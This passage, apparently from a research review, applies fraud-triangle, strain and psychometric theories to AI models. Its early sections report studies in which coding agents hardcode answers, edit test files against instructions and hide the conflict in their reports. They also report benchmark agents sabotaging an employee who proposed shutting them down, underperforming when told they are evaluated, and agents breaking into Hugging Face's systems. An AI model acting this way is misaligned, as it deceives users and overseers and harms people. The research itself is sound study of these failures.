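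The auditor note is a weak test of routine activity theory because a capable guardian can stop the act, while the note is only a sentence in the prompt about a later review. Ozer and Nti suggest that a better safeguard would check the finished code against independent tests drawn from the specification.

### What the models said and did

GPT-5.6 chose no shortcuts in its 200 dilemmas, and when it played a person with human impulses, it gave moral reasons for 88 of its 100 refusals. Yet it cheated in 86% of the coding tasks. Kimi and Gemini showed the same gap between stated and actual behavior, choosing zero and two shortcuts respectively in 200 dilemmas. Across the five registered models at three levels of pressure, the correlation between stated and actual shortcuts was weak and imprecise (Spearman's ρ = .30, p = .27).

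A model's answers to the dilemmas were therefore a poor guide to its behaviour on the coding tasks, just as people's attitudes are often a poor guide to what they do. But the dilemmas and the coding tasks also posed different problems. The dilemmas offered an honest and a dishonest option, so the model only had to choose. In the coding tasks, the agent had to recognise that satisfying the test was dishonest, even though its instructions made passing the tests the condition for acceptance.

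### Could ambiguous instructions explain the cheating?

The instructions did not cover conflicts between the tests and the specification. A programmer in a real company might conclude that the specification was out of date and that the tests reflected what the client wanted. On this view, much of the "cheating" is a reasonable guess about what an unclear request meant.

Ozer and Nti's last exploratory experiment supports this explanation. They added a passage stating that the specification takes priority and that the agent should leave the contradicting test failing and explain the conflict. None of the seven models cheated in 280 episodes, with or without pressure. In the matching episodes without the passage, the five models that cheated did so 88% of the time.

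Ozer and Nti describe the addition as one sentence that states a norm, and they relate it to Merton's claim that people innovate when a culture stresses goals over rules. But the addition also states that reporting a conflict is an acceptable outcome. This gives agents a legitimate way to finish the task, which, according to Merton's theory, should reduce cheating even if they already knew the rule. The experiment can't separate this effect from the effect of stating the norm.

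Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, tested two changes separately on eight models, using nine programming problems with faulty checkers. One was a written policy that prohibited hardcoded answers and edits to the tests, and the other was a tool for reporting faults to an independent authority. Gomez took the idea for the tool from situational crime prevention, which tries to prevent crime by changing the circumstances in which people offend.

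| What the agent had | Rate of reward hacking |
|---|---|
| Neither | 23.6% |
| A brief instruction in the prompt | 16.9% |
| The reporting tool | 15.0% |
| The policy | 9.7% |
| The policy and the reporting tool | 5.3% |

The policy and the tool both reduced cheating, and they worked best together. Gomez found no detectable loss in the number of problems solved. With both in place, six of the eight models stopped cheating entirely, but the other two, both Gemini models, still cheated. A clear rule was therefore not enough for every model, which suggests that ambiguity is only part of the explanation.

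Ambiguity is also a poor excuse for some of the behaviour Ozer and Nti observed. Qwen and DeepSeek edited the test file in 27 episodes, although they had been clearly told not to. In 34% of the 467 cheating episodes, two model judges agreed that the agent had called its approach a hack, hardcoding or cheating in its reasoning. In an overlapping group, also 34%, the agent recognised the conflict in its reasoning but left it out of its report or misdescribed the code. An agent that honestly believed the tests were right could still have told the user about the contradiction, as Kimi usually did.

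The overall cheating rate probably measures how models resolve an unexplained conflict between instructions. Concealment is better evidence of misconduct because the user would want to know about the conflict whichever instruction took priority.

### Comparing the conditions for fraud

Qi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Language Models Cross the Line?*, combined the fraud diamond and the capable guardian into their Diamond-Guardian framework. They planned 39,165 episodes with seven open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, and analysed 39,077. Depending on the task, the models had to file a record that matched the facts, complete a job with an approved tool while a risky one was also available, or answer questions as well as they could.

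In each comparison, Qi and colleagues changed one condition and kept the model and scenario the same. They also checked that the models could do what the task required. For example, the models filed a faithful record in 94.5% of episodes under the ordinary filing rule, so a lack of ability alone does not explain the later false records. In the table, a "case" is one model in one scenario.

| Element | Change in condition | Result |
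|---|---|---|
| Rationalization | An internal reporting rule that conflicts with the facts replaces the ordinary rule | False records rose from 1.2% to 24.8%. The rate rose in 18 of 35 cases and fell in none. |
| Rationalization | An instruction to answer incorrectly if a correct answer could help someone cause harm | Accuracy fell by 19.6 to 39.3 points on hazardous questions and by 0.2 to 3.8 points on harmless ones. |
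| Opportunity | The approved tool fails permanently instead of temporarily | Use of the risky tool rose in 18 of 21 cases and fell in none. |
| Capability | The risky tool becomes simpler to use | Use rose in most biology and chemistry cases and fell in most cybersecurity cases. |
| Pressure | A statement links the outcome to the interests of the model's role or the party it represents | False records fell from 36.7% to 32.5%. |
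| Pressure | A statement of a preferred outcome | The rate of false records rose in 16 of 35 cases and fell in 9. |
| Guardian | A notice that the task is an evaluation | False records fell from 32.4% to 25.4% when models worked with tools. |

Qi and colleagues conclude that rationalization and opportunity changed the models' behaviour more consistently than pressure did. This describes their data accurately, but the averages hide how often the models refused to act. Under the conflicting reporting rule, they refused to complete the record in 210 of 420 episodes, about twice as often as they filed a false one. The averages also hide that the weak results for pressure come partly from small samples. For the risky tool, each of the 336 comparisons had at most six episodes per side, so a moderate effect could easily go unnoticed.

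A lower number isn't always better, as the effect of the evaluation notice also shows. The notice slightly lowered accuracy on hazardous questions relative to harmless ones in six of the seven models. The task was to answer every question as well as possible, so this drop was a violation, even though it may look cautious.

### Is an instruction a rationalization?

In the fraud triangle, a rationalization is an excuse offenders give themselves, such as an embezzler deciding that she is only borrowing the money. If her manager orders her to move the money, she may comply without needing an excuse. Both "rationalization" conditions in the study resemble such an order more than an excuse.

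Qi and colleagues classify the instructions as rationalizations because each gives the model a reason or an authorization for the act. They compare the instruction about hazardous questions to an appeal to higher loyalties, one of Sykes and Matza's original techniques of neutralization. They acknowledge that the models may simply have been following instructions that came with a justification. This explanation seems more likely, especially for the hazardous questions, because the system prompt told the models to follow any special rule for choosing answers.

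A better test would offer an excuse without any authority behind it. Ozer, Akgul and Chakravorty (2026) ran a similar test in *Do Machines Learn Deviance From Their Peers?*, a preregistered follow-up to Ozer and Nti's coding experiment. A scripted teammate announced that it had hardcoded an answer and added, "Everyone does it with these broken suites." The agents cheated in 66.2% of episodes after this message and in 62.9% when the teammate stayed silent. The difference may have been small partly because some models already cheated nearly always or never. The message also combined an excuse with an example of cheating, so the excuse alone may have had even less effect. On this evidence, instructions changed behaviour substantially and excuses may have changed it slightly, although the tasks were too different for a direct comparison.

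### AM-BENCH and the fraud triangle

*AM-BENCH* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is a benchmark built around the fraud triangle. It contains 35 scenarios, one for each combination of seven industries and five threats to an agent. In one, an AI agent at an insurance company processes the expense claims of an employee who has recommended shutting the agent down. The agent can judge the claims on their merits or delay them with unsupported suspicions of fraud. It discovers both the threat and the opportunity during its ordinary work.

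Zhang and colleagues ran ten models 25 times on each scenario. They also removed the threat, the opportunity or both. The table shows the percentage of runs in which a model judge found misconduct.

| Model | Neither | Threat only | Opportunity only | Both present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.3 | 34.9 | 34.5 | 62.1 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.7 | 14.1 | 35.1 | 54.6 |
| Grok 4.20 | 1.3 | 9.5 | 31.2 | 36.3 |
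| DeepSeek-R1 | 1.1 | 6.7 | 18.4 | 33.1 |
| GPT-5.4 nano | 0.8 | 5.0 | 20.2 | 18.5 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 0.5 | 2.3 | 18.1 | 14.3 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.3 | 2.3 | 8.9 | 12.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.0 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 7.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 4.2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.0 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Unweighted mean | 0.5 | 8.0 | 17.2 | 24.3 |

Removing the threat or the opportunity does not bring misconduct close to zero, as it should if the triangle's conditions are all necessary. The average rate is 17.2% with only an opportunity and 8.0% with only a threat. The two effects are mostly additive. From a baseline of 0.5% with neither, a threat adds 7.5 points and an opportunity adds 16.7, which predicts 24.7% when both are present, close to the observed 24.3%. Necessary conditions should have little effect separately and a large effect together.

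The benchmark can't show whether the triangle's conditions are necessary, because Zhang and colleagues removed only the threat and the opportunity they had planted. An agent that can send email may still find a way to influence people, and its assigned goal may put it under pressure even without a threat.

Zhang and colleagues also redefined two of the three elements. Pressure became a threat to one of five things that, according to a theory in AI safety, almost any capable agent would want: its continued existence, its current goals, better reasoning, better tools and more resources. Rationalization became "reasoning", which a model judge assesses by checking whether the agent noticed the threat, noticed the opportunity, recognised that using it would be wrong, and gave a reason for its choice.

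An agent that refuses to misbehave can get full marks for reasoning, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 got full marks in 99.8% of runs. In the original theory, rationalization helps a person commit fraud, so the model with the least misconduct should not score highest on it. Zhang and colleagues also measured reasoning as an outcome rather than varying it as a condition. They therefore tested versions of two of the fraud triangle's three elements and used the triangle mainly as a checklist for designing scenarios.

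The checklist was still useful because it led the researchers to remove threats and opportunities separately, which many evaluations don't do, and to record what the agents had noticed. For example, GPT-5.4 mini behaved acceptably in most runs, but in nearly half of all its runs it did so without showing any awareness of the opportunity, so it might behave worse if it noticed the opportunity more often.

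### Three meanings of pressure

These studies seem to disagree about whether pressure makes agents break rules, but they use the word for different things.

| Study | What counts as pressure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Ozer and Nti | Criticized failures or a shutdown threat, stated in the prompt | The combined effect did not survive correction. In exploratory results, only criticized failures raised cheating. |
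| Qi and colleagues | Mostly statements about incentives, goals, consequences or who benefits | Mixed directions |
| Zhang and colleagues | A threat to the agent's existence, goals, abilities, tools or resources, discovered during the task | Mean misconduct rose from 17.2% to 24.3% when an opportunity was present. |

Shutdown threats made no difference in the coding tasks, but AM-BENCH's scenarios with a threat to the agent's existence were among those with the most misconduct. Ozer and Nti suggest that models may take an explicit threat as a sign that they are being tested. Alternatively, AM-BENCH's shutdown scenarios may have happened to offer more tempting opportunities, since Zhang and colleagues did not combine every threat with every kind of opportunity.

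A larger problem is that Qi and colleagues count the permanent failure of the approved tool as an opportunity, even though the risky tool was equally available when the failure was temporary. The permanent failure instead meant that the agent could no longer finish the job legitimately, and no reply that complied with the rules would end the task. Merton would call that strain. If we classify the condition his way, the study shows that blocked goals matter and that statements about what is at stake have less consistent effects. The ranking of opportunity above pressure therefore depends partly on which theory is used to label the conditions.

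Ozer and Nti could not test Merton's main prediction because none of their tasks could be completed honestly. Gomez included nine problems with working checkers for comparison, and agents almost never cheated on those. This result fits Merton's prediction, but the two sets of problems may have differed in other ways, and an agent that can pass honestly has little reason to cheat.

Evidence from outside these experiments supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, agents in an OpenAI cybersecurity evaluation broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The evaluation had 898 tasks, including 198 that no model had ever solved, and 93% of the agents' discussion with each other was about those 198. But in tests by the UK AI Security Institute, where faulty prompts left some agents without a permitted solution, agents with correct instructions took similar unauthorised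 actions. Lemieux and Abouzeid therefore want researchers to compare agents' behaviour on solvable and unsolvable tasks under identical safeguards.

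## Personality, values and the gap between words and actions

In the coding experiments described above, several models that chose the honest option in hypothetical dilemmas then cheated on real tasks. Psychologists have known about a similar problem in people for almost a century, because much of what they know about personality and values comes from self-reports, people's answers to questions about themselves. Researchers now give the same questionnaires to language models. Asking a model 44 questions takes far less work than observing it in dozens of situations, so the questionnaires would be valuable if the answers predicted behaviour.

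### Traits, values and attitudes

Trait theory gives a reason to expect questionnaire answers to match behavior. In 1937 the psychologist Gordon Allport described a trait as a stable tendency that leads to different behavior in different situations. An agreeable person, for example, might comfort a friend or accept a compromise. If a few such tendencies shape both what people say about themselves and what they do, a short questionnaire can predict how they act. The most widely used list of traits is the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism (proneness to anxiety and other negative emotions). The Big Five Inventory measures them with 44 statements that people rate from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 5 ("strongly agree").

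Shalom Schwartz's theory of basic values sorts 56 things people may consider important, such as wealth, loyalty and equality, into ten types by the motive behind them. The types form a circle in which neighbours are compatible and opposites conflict, so people who care most about power should tend to care less about equality.

The sociologist Richard LaPiere gave psychologists an early reason to doubt that people do what they say they would. In the early 1930s, when prejudice against Chinese people was strong in the United States, he travelled the country with a Chinese couple. They visited 251 hotels and restaurants, and only one turned them away. He later wrote to the same places to ask whether they would accept Chinese guests, and over 90% of those that replied said no. The comparison is imperfect, because the person who answered the letter may not have been the one at the desk, and the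 couple arrived with a white professor. The letter also asked about Chinese guests in general, while the clerk met two particular, polite people.

Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein held that an attitude best predicts an action when the question measuring it specifies the same action, target, context and time. Ajzen's theory of planned behaviour accordingly predicts an action from the intention to perform it, which depends on the person's attitude to the action, the social pressure they perceive and how much control they think they have. *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026) summarises research showing that, in people, broad traits rarely correlate with a specific behaviour above about .20, while intentions reach about .47. Squaring these correlations shows that traits usually account for no more than about 4% of the variation in behaviour, and intentions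 for about 22%. A personality questionnaire that only weakly predicted a model's behaviour would therefore be doing about as well as it does for people.

### The Personality Illusion

In *The Personality Illusion*, Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) gave the Big Five Inventory and a questionnaire on self-regulation to 12 instruction-tuned models, ranging from the small Qwen2.5 1.5B to GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The smaller models' answers looked more like a personality after instruction tuning. Compared with versions that had only been pre-trained, these models described themselves as more open and agreeable and less neurotic, and most of their trait scores varied less from run to run.

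The 12 models then did tasks for which research on people predicts how personality relates to behavior. In a card game, the model decides how many of 32 cards to turn over, knowing that some win points and others lose them. Extraverted people tend to take more risks, so models with more extraverted profiles should turn over more cards. In a test of sycophancy, the model answers a moral dilemma and then sees it again with a user's opposing opinion. Agreeable people should be more likely to change their answer. The other tasks measured social bias, how well a model's confidence matched its accuracy, and whether that confidence stayed the same when the model reviewed its answer.

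About 24% of the associations between traits and tasks were statistically significant, compared with the roughly 5% expected by chance, so the models' answers had some relation to their behaviour. But only 52% of the significant associations were in the same direction as in people, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. A developer who used findings about people to interpret a model's profile would have been wrong about half the time.

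Qwen3-235B was the one exception. When Han and colleagues counted the direction of every association, significant or not, it matched the human pattern in 82% of cases. GPT-4o reached 68% and Claude 64%, but their confidence intervals included the chance level of 50%. Larger models may be more coherent, but with 12 models in the study, Qwen's result could also be luck.

Persona prompts changed words more than actions. Telling a model to be agreeable sharply raised its self-reported agreeableness, but had small and inconsistent effects on its sycophancy. A persona with strong self-regulation had no reliable effect on risk-taking. In an earlier benchmark, *Quantifying AI Psychology*, Li, Huang and colleagues (2024) asked nine models for open-ended responses to short scenarios. By contrast, a persona prompt moved the average ratings of those responses close to the top of the scale. A model can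 write in character when responding to a scenario, but in the card game it only makes a decision. Personas may therefore change how a model writes about a situation more easily than they change what it chooses.

The study's design also limits what it can show about trait theory, which concerns differences between individuals. Han and colleagues mainly compared each model with itself. They varied the temperature, random seed and system prompt, and checked whether the model's questionnaire answers and behaviour changed together. A model with a perfectly stable personality would show no such changes, and so no correlation.

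### Asking about a specific behaviour

Kocielnik and colleagues repeated their test in 2026 with 11 models, including newer ones such as Claude 4.5 Haiku. This time they compared Big Five statements with questions based on the theory of planned behaviour. For the card game, for instance, they asked whether the model intended to turn over cards carefully.

Big Five scores again failed to predict behavior, even when the questionnaire and the task were in the same conversation. The correlation was statistically significant in three of 88 combinations of model, task and trait, and only one of those three was in the expected direction. Qwen's earlier success did not recur, and its average correlation was about .08.

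The specific questions predicted behaviour much better, although mostly when the model could still see its earlier answers. The table shows the average correlation between self-report and behaviour. The last column shows how closely a model's behaviour in one setting matched its behaviour in the other.

| Behaviour | Same conversation | Separate conversations | Repeatability of the behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
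| Honesty (well-judged confidence) | .67 | .53 | .45 |
| Sycophancy | .47 | −.07 | −.02 |
| Risk-taking | .22 | .12 | .41 |
| Implicit bias | −.59 | −.66 | .98 |

Sycophancy shows why the same-conversation figures can mislead. The models' self-reports were fairly similar in the same-conversation and separate-conversation settings (r = .59), but their sycophancy in one setting was unrelated to their sycophancy in the other. The questions seem to have changed the behaviour they were supposed to predict, because a model that had just evaluated a policy tended to follow it. Separate conversations are the more realistic test, since users rarely ask a model about its intentions just before it acts.

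The result for implicit bias is stable. The more strongly a model's answers expressed an intention to categorise people without bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues consider this consistent with psychological theory, since people who try hard to suppress a bias sometimes show more of it. That reading may be right, but a developer who took the answers at face value would have mistaken the more biased models for the less biased ones.

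Only two of the 11 models, Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B, kept a clearly positive overall correlation between self-reports and behaviour in separate conversations. Persona prompts generally made self-reports more consistent between conversations, but they did not restore the link to behaviour in any of the other nine.

### Does the questionnaire measure the same thing?

Prediction could also fail because a questionnaire measures one thing in people and another in models. Psychologists usually assume that the answer to item $i$ depends on a trait they can't observe:

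$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $X_i$ is the answer to item $i$, $\xi$ is the respondent's level of the trait, $\alpha_i$ is a baseline and $\varepsilon_i$ is noise. The loading $\lambda_i$ measures how strongly the answer depends on the trait. "I am talkative" should have a positive loading on extraversion, and "I tend to be quiet" should have a negative one. Factor analysis estimates the loadings from the correlations between items, which shows whether the items group together as the theory predicts.

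To compare scores between two groups, researchers need measurement invariance. *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025), a position paper, gives the formal condition:

$$F(X \mid \xi = y,\, g) = F(X \mid \xi = y)$$

$F$ is the distribution of answers and $g$ is the group. The condition means that respondents with the same level of the trait should give answers with the same average and spread, whichever group they belong to. It would fail if, for example, training that rewarded enthusiasm made models agree with sociable statements regardless of their level of extraversion.

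Average scores can hide contradictory answers. *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (Sühr, Samadi and colleagues, 2023) found that models answered reverse-coded items, where agreement counts against the trait, differently from people. Suppose a model gives a 4 out of 5 to both "I am extraverted" and "I am introverted". Reverse scoring turns the second 4 into a 2, so the average is 3, the same score a moderately extraverted person would get.

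*Cognitive Phantoms in LLMs Through the Lens of Latent Variables* (Peereboom, Schwabe and Kleinberg, 2024) compared answers from 365 people with about 400 sets of answers from each of three GPT models. It used a 60-item personality questionnaire and a 42-item questionnaire on "dark" traits such as sadistic cruelty. On the personality questionnaire, people's answers grouped roughly as the theory predicts, but answers from GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 did not. The main factor in each model's answers consisted almost entirely of reverse-scored items, so it probably reflected how those items were worded. GPT-4 Turbo answered some items the same way every time, which made factor analysis impossible.

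GPT-3.5's average sadism score was higher than people's. But its sadism score rose with its score for honesty and humility (r = .40), while in people the two are negatively correlated (r = −.33). The sadism score evidently didn't mean the same thing for GPT-3.5 as for a person, so the higher average wouldn't have justified an alarming headline.

All three models are now obsolete. Peereboom and colleagues also had to treat repeated answers from one model as if they came from a population, which they acknowledge is the wrong comparison if a model is more like a single person. Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026), in *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, avoided this problem by treating 50 models as 50 respondents. They reduced each of 45 questionnaires to one score per model and found that a single component explained 47.1% of the variation in the scores. Theories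 about humans would not lead us to expect so much overlap, because the questionnaires covered subjects as different as empathy, mindfulness and the need for certainty.

The component partly reflects how readily a model claims to have experiences. Models at one end agreed more with statements about inner life, while those at the other end gave more socially desirable answers. When told to answer as a typical human, the models disagreed less on some items, and a score based on those items correlated at .86 with the component. Two models with different empathy scores may therefore differ mainly in how readily they say they have feelings. This explanation is incomplete, because the properties that human raters assessed accounted for only 22.1% of the differences in how items related to the component. Some earlier models would not answer such questions. *Do LLMs Have Distinct and Consistent Personality?*,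 a 2024 paper that introduced the TRAIT test, reports that models refused nearly half the items on standard self-assessment questionnaires.

### A questionnaire written for models

Contreras (2026), in *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models*, tried to remove this difficulty by asking models about things they observably do, such as refusing harmless requests or adding disclaimers. In a preregistered study, 25 models answered 300 such items 30 times each. The answers formed five consistent factors, which Contreras named responsiveness, deference, guardedness, boldness and verbosity. The questionnaire did well on the usual internal checks.

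Contreras then collected 2,500 open-ended replies from the same models and had 151 people rate a sample of them. The average correlation between self-report and human ratings was .09 (95% confidence interval −.07 to .18). The study is a closer test of trait theory than *The Personality Illusion* because it compares different models, as psychologists compare different people.

The correlation was highest for verbosity (.40), although self-reported verbosity hardly predicted how many words a model wrote (r = .12). It was lowest for guardedness (−.14), even though raters agreed more about guardedness than about any other factor. Claude Opus 4.6 described itself as much less guarded than the average model, but people rated it slightly more guarded. With only 25 models, each factor's correlation is imprecise. Four of the five correlations stayed near zero after Contreras corrected for the unreliability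 of the ratings.

Using model judges could have hidden the problem. On responsiveness, the models' self-reports correlated at .53 with the judges' ratings but only .18 with people's. The difference was barely significant (p = .042) in a single test, so it needs replication. If it replicates, the judges' ratings and the self-reports may both reflect an idea of good assistance that people don't fully share, and agreement between them is weak evidence that either is right.

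Models may still have stable tendencies. People and model judges agreed moderately about how the 25 models differed (r = .51), so there were real differences that a good measure could find. Some tendencies may be visible inside a model. Zhang, Wang and Su (2026), in *From Representations to Behaviors*, searched an 8-billion-parameter model for internal features that were more active in, for example, agreeable than disagreeable reactions to the same situation. They selected one feature for each Big Five trait. Strengthening or weakening a feature moved the model's choices toward or away from that trait in a separate set of situations and changed its performance on social tasks. The experiment shows that researchers can control a trait-like tendency in one small model, but it doesn't show that the model's questionnaire answers measure that tendency.

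### From questionnaire items to advice

Another approach draws on human questionnaires but doesn't ask the model to describe itself. *Evaluating Alignment of Behavioral Dispositions in LLMs* (Taubenfeld, Gekhman and colleagues, 2026), a study led by Google Research, turns questionnaire items on empathy, emotion regulation, assertiveness and impulsiveness into situational judgment tests. Employers have long used such tests, which describe a realistic problem and ask candidates what they would do.

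One empathy item concerns trying to put yourself in someone's shoes when you are upset with them. This is ambiguous for an assistant, which could take the user's perspective or the other person's, so the researchers reworded it as a recommendation that people who are upset with someone should try to see things from that person's side. A language model then wrote 16 scenarios for each reworded item, each with one action that follows the recommendation and one that goes against it. A scenario for this item might involve a user whose flatmate held a loud party the night before an exam, and who could either first consider the flatmate's perspective or complain at once.

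Three people checked every scenario, and ten others chose which of the two actions they preferred. The model under test gave advice in its own words instead of answering a multiple-choice question, and was told to commit to one course of action. A model judge then matched the advice to one of the two actions. If six of the ten people prefer to consider the flatmate's view and the model recommends this in 19 of 20 replies, the rates are 60% and 95%, a gap of 35 percentage points.

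Taubenfeld and colleagues tested 25 models on the 2,262 scenarios that remained after filtering. Where people were evenly divided, a model gave the same advice more than 91% of the time on average. One person asked 20 times would probably repeat themselves too, so a fairer comparison takes one reply from each of ten different models. These replies still agreed more than 83% of the time. A user who asks a second assistant for another opinion will therefore often get the same one. If millions of people ask the same few models, one side of a reasonable disagreement could become the standard advice, though the researchers do not argue that a model should copy the spread of human opinion.

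In scenarios where eight of the ten people agreed, even the strongest models recommended the opposite action roughly 15 to 20% of the time. In one, a user has five minutes to buy a cheap trip to Iceland and hasn't checked their savings or work schedule. All ten people said to wait, but Grok 4 said to book. Other cases are more debatable. Nine in ten people thought a manager should hide their fear of layoffs from a worried team, while Claude Sonnet 4 recommended admitting it. The majority preference shows what people expect, which isn't always the best advice.

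The models also rated their agreement with the reworded items. All 25 rated themselves in the lower half of the impulsiveness scale, yet most recommended the impulsive action in more than half of the scenarios where people disagreed. These two results aren't directly comparable, because the advice also depends on how attractive the scenario makes each action. The rankings are stronger evidence, because the models that reported more of a trait often didn't show more of it in their advice. The test also measures only advice, and a model that tells users to be patient may still be hasty when it works as an agent.

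### Stated values and chosen actions

The value-action gap is social psychologists' term for the mismatch between what people say they value and what they do. In *Mind the Value-Action Gap*, Shen, Clark and Mitra (2025) tested seven language models for this gap, using Schwartz's 56 values. They combined 12 countries with 11 topics, such as work and religion, to make 132 settings. For each value in each setting, they generated one action that expresses the value and one that rejects it, for a total of 14,784 actions. They first asked each model whether it agreed with the value in that setting. In a separate task, they had it choose between the two actions.

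Shen and colleagues report substantial gaps between the values that models state and the choices they make. They base this on F1 scores, where 1 is perfect agreement, that averaged from 0.18 for GPT-3.5 to 0.56 for GPT-4o-mini. But these scores depend only on the values that a model rejects in at least one task, and the models accepted most values in both. If a model rejects 20 of 100 values in its statements and 20 in its choices, with 12 in common, its statements and choices match on 84 values, but the F1 score is only 0.6.

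The raw counts are less dramatic, with statements and choices disagreeing in 14 to 19% of the 7,392 pairs. If the two tasks were unrelated and the model accepted 75% of values in each, statements and choices would disagree in about 38% of pairs. The models' stated values therefore partly predicted their choices. Differences between countries also need caution. GPT-4o-mini scored 0.67 for the United States and 0.47 for the Philippines, but part of that difference could come from how many values it rejected for each country.

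Some of the mismatches may also arise because the actions don't clearly represent the values. GPT-4o-mini, for example, disagreed with "social power" in the context of work in India, but chose an action that involved making decisions for a team, delegating tasks and enforcing deadlines, which many people would call ordinary management. Choosing between two written descriptions is also closer to answering a second questionnaire than to acting, as LaPiere's hotels did when they gave the couple a room, so the study mostly compares two kinds of statement.

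### When self-reports are useful

Self-reports match behavior better when the question is about the world. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) gave models descriptions of patients and asked for the probability that each had chronic kidney disease. They also asked for decisions, such as whether to test the patient or accept a bet on the diagnosis. If a model acts on a belief, a single number for each patient should account for all these answers. They estimated that number from some of a model's answers and used it to predict the rest.

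This worked well for the most capable models, both here and when they played a game of hidden roles or forecast the results of social science experiments. The predictions ranked cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, and the models' stated probabilities measured the underlying number well. Weaker models were much less predictable. The success fits Ajzen and Fishbein's principle, because the probability and the decision concerned the same patient and drew on the same information. A statement such as "I am cautious" doesn't refer to a particular patient or decision.

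A developer would therefore learn more about how cautious a medical assistant is by asking it for probabilities and decisions on realistic cases than by giving it a personality test. Questions about intentions could be a quick first check if someone has already shown, in separate conversations, that the model's answers predict the behaviour in question. The results for Claude 4.5 Haiku and Llama 3.3 70B suggest that stated intentions can sometimes predict behaviour, but the results for the other nine models show why the developer would need to check again after switching models.

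Self-reports are also worth studying for their own sake, because users ask assistants what they are like and may rely on the answer. If a model's self-report describes it as cautious but it gives reckless advice, the description is itself a fault that a developer should correct. Researchers can find this fault only by collecting both the self-report and the behaviour.

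## Theories of group behaviour and teams of AI agents

Developers increasingly split a task among several AI agents, and agents that work for different people use the same calendars, budgets and servers. A model that behaves well alone may behave differently in a group, as people do. Recent experiments on this question use four theories of human groups, which concern conformity, group identity, responsibility and shared resources.

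### What the theories predict

In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, a participant had to say which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Several people secretly working for Asch first gave the same wrong answer aloud, and participants repeated it about a third of the time. A single ally who gave the right answer cut that to about 5.5%. Morton Deutsch and Harold Gerard later distinguished informational influence (using others' answers as evidence) from normative influence (seeking their approval). Normative influence should be stronger when the others can see a model's answer, and stronger still if they will judge it or work with the model again.

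According to Henri Tajfel and John Turner's social identity theory, people draw part of their self-image from the groups they belong to, and even an arbitrary group can make them favour its members. Turner's self-categorization theory adds that, once people have a group boundary in mind, they see themselves and others more as typical group members than as individuals, so they should conform more to their own group. In a version of Asch's experiment by Dominic Abrams and colleagues, people gave the wrong answer 58% of the time when members of their own group had given it, and 8% of the time when members of another group had.

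John Darley and Bibb Latané found in 1968 that people are less likely to help in an emergency if they believe others have noticed it too. They attributed this to diffusion of responsibility, in which each bystander feels only partly responsible. If this also applies to AI agents, a team would probably fail to act on some dangers that a single agent would have dealt with, and putting one agent in charge would probably help.

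Garrett Hardin argued in 1968 that herders overuse a common pasture because each gets the full benefit of adding a cow but bears only part of the damage. Elinor Ostrom later documented communities that avoid this by agreeing on rules and enforcing them. If AI agents behave the same way, those working for different users will overuse a shared resource, but will take less if they can make and enforce agreements.

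### Evidence, approval or recognition

Most conformity tests use questions with a right answer, where following others can be sensible. In *Large Language Models Exhibit Normative Conformity*, Bito, Nishimoto and colleagues (2026) used a question without one, asking six models to vote on whether to display apples or bananas in a room. The prompt gave each model a private preference and said that the other participants wanted the other fruit. Four of the six models switched to the others' choice more often when the ballot carried their name. Five switched more often when told that the vote would affect a later evaluation, and five did so when the others had seen the room and so might know something useful.

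Bito and colleagues chose these conditions because research on people had linked them to the two influences, so the theory did predict the result. But the extra sentences may also work as hints. A prompt that mentions an evaluation just after reporting everyone's opinion suggests which vote the evaluators would like, and a model trained to follow instructions may vote that way without having anything like a wish for approval.

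Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Disentangling the Drivers of LLM Social Conformity*, tried to measure the two influences separately. Nine models each received a private clue and the verdicts of one to three advisers. The prompt stated that every source was right with the same probability $q$. The model's odds on answer A over answer B should then follow

$$\ln\frac{P(A)}{P(B)} = (w_c\,c + w_a\,a)\,\ln\frac{q}{1-q}$$

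where $c$ is 1 if the clue favours A and −1 if it favours B, and $a$ is the number of advisers for A minus the number for B. An ideal reasoner would set both weights, $w_c$ and $w_a$, to 1. Zhong and colleagues predicted that models would overweight the advisers when $q$ was low. In a legal task with $q$ at 55%, the advisers' weight was indeed 1.55, against 0.81 for the clue. They interpret this as something like normative influence, which appears under high uncertainty.

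There is a simpler reading. Each weight implies that the model treats an adviser as having a certain accuracy, which may differ from the accuracy stated in the prompt:

| Task | Stated accuracy | Weight on advisers | Accuracy the weight implies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal | 55% | 1.55 | 58% |
| Medical | 67% | 0.66 | 61% |
| Investment | 70% | 0.71 | 65% |

The implied accuracies vary less than the stated ones. If models pull every stated probability toward a middle value, they will overweight weak advisers and underweight strong ones even without social pressure. This doesn't explain why the legal clue got less weight than the advisers, but a model might assume that an experienced lawyer is right more than 55% of the time, whatever the prompt says. The experiment also used a different scenario for each level of uncertainty, so it can't separate the effect of uncertainty from that of the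 legal setting.

A model may also recognise the experiment. Bose (2026), in *Recognition, Simulation, and Refusal*, gave Asch's task to OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120B. The model conformed 83.3% of the time when the prompt named the Asch experiment, but never when the prompt described a routine group task. In its conforming answers, it stated the correct line and then followed the group. Two Llama models hardly conformed with either prompt. For gpt-oss, the high figure seems to reflect what the model learned about Asch's participants, or how it interprets the label as an instruction.

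### Following one's own group

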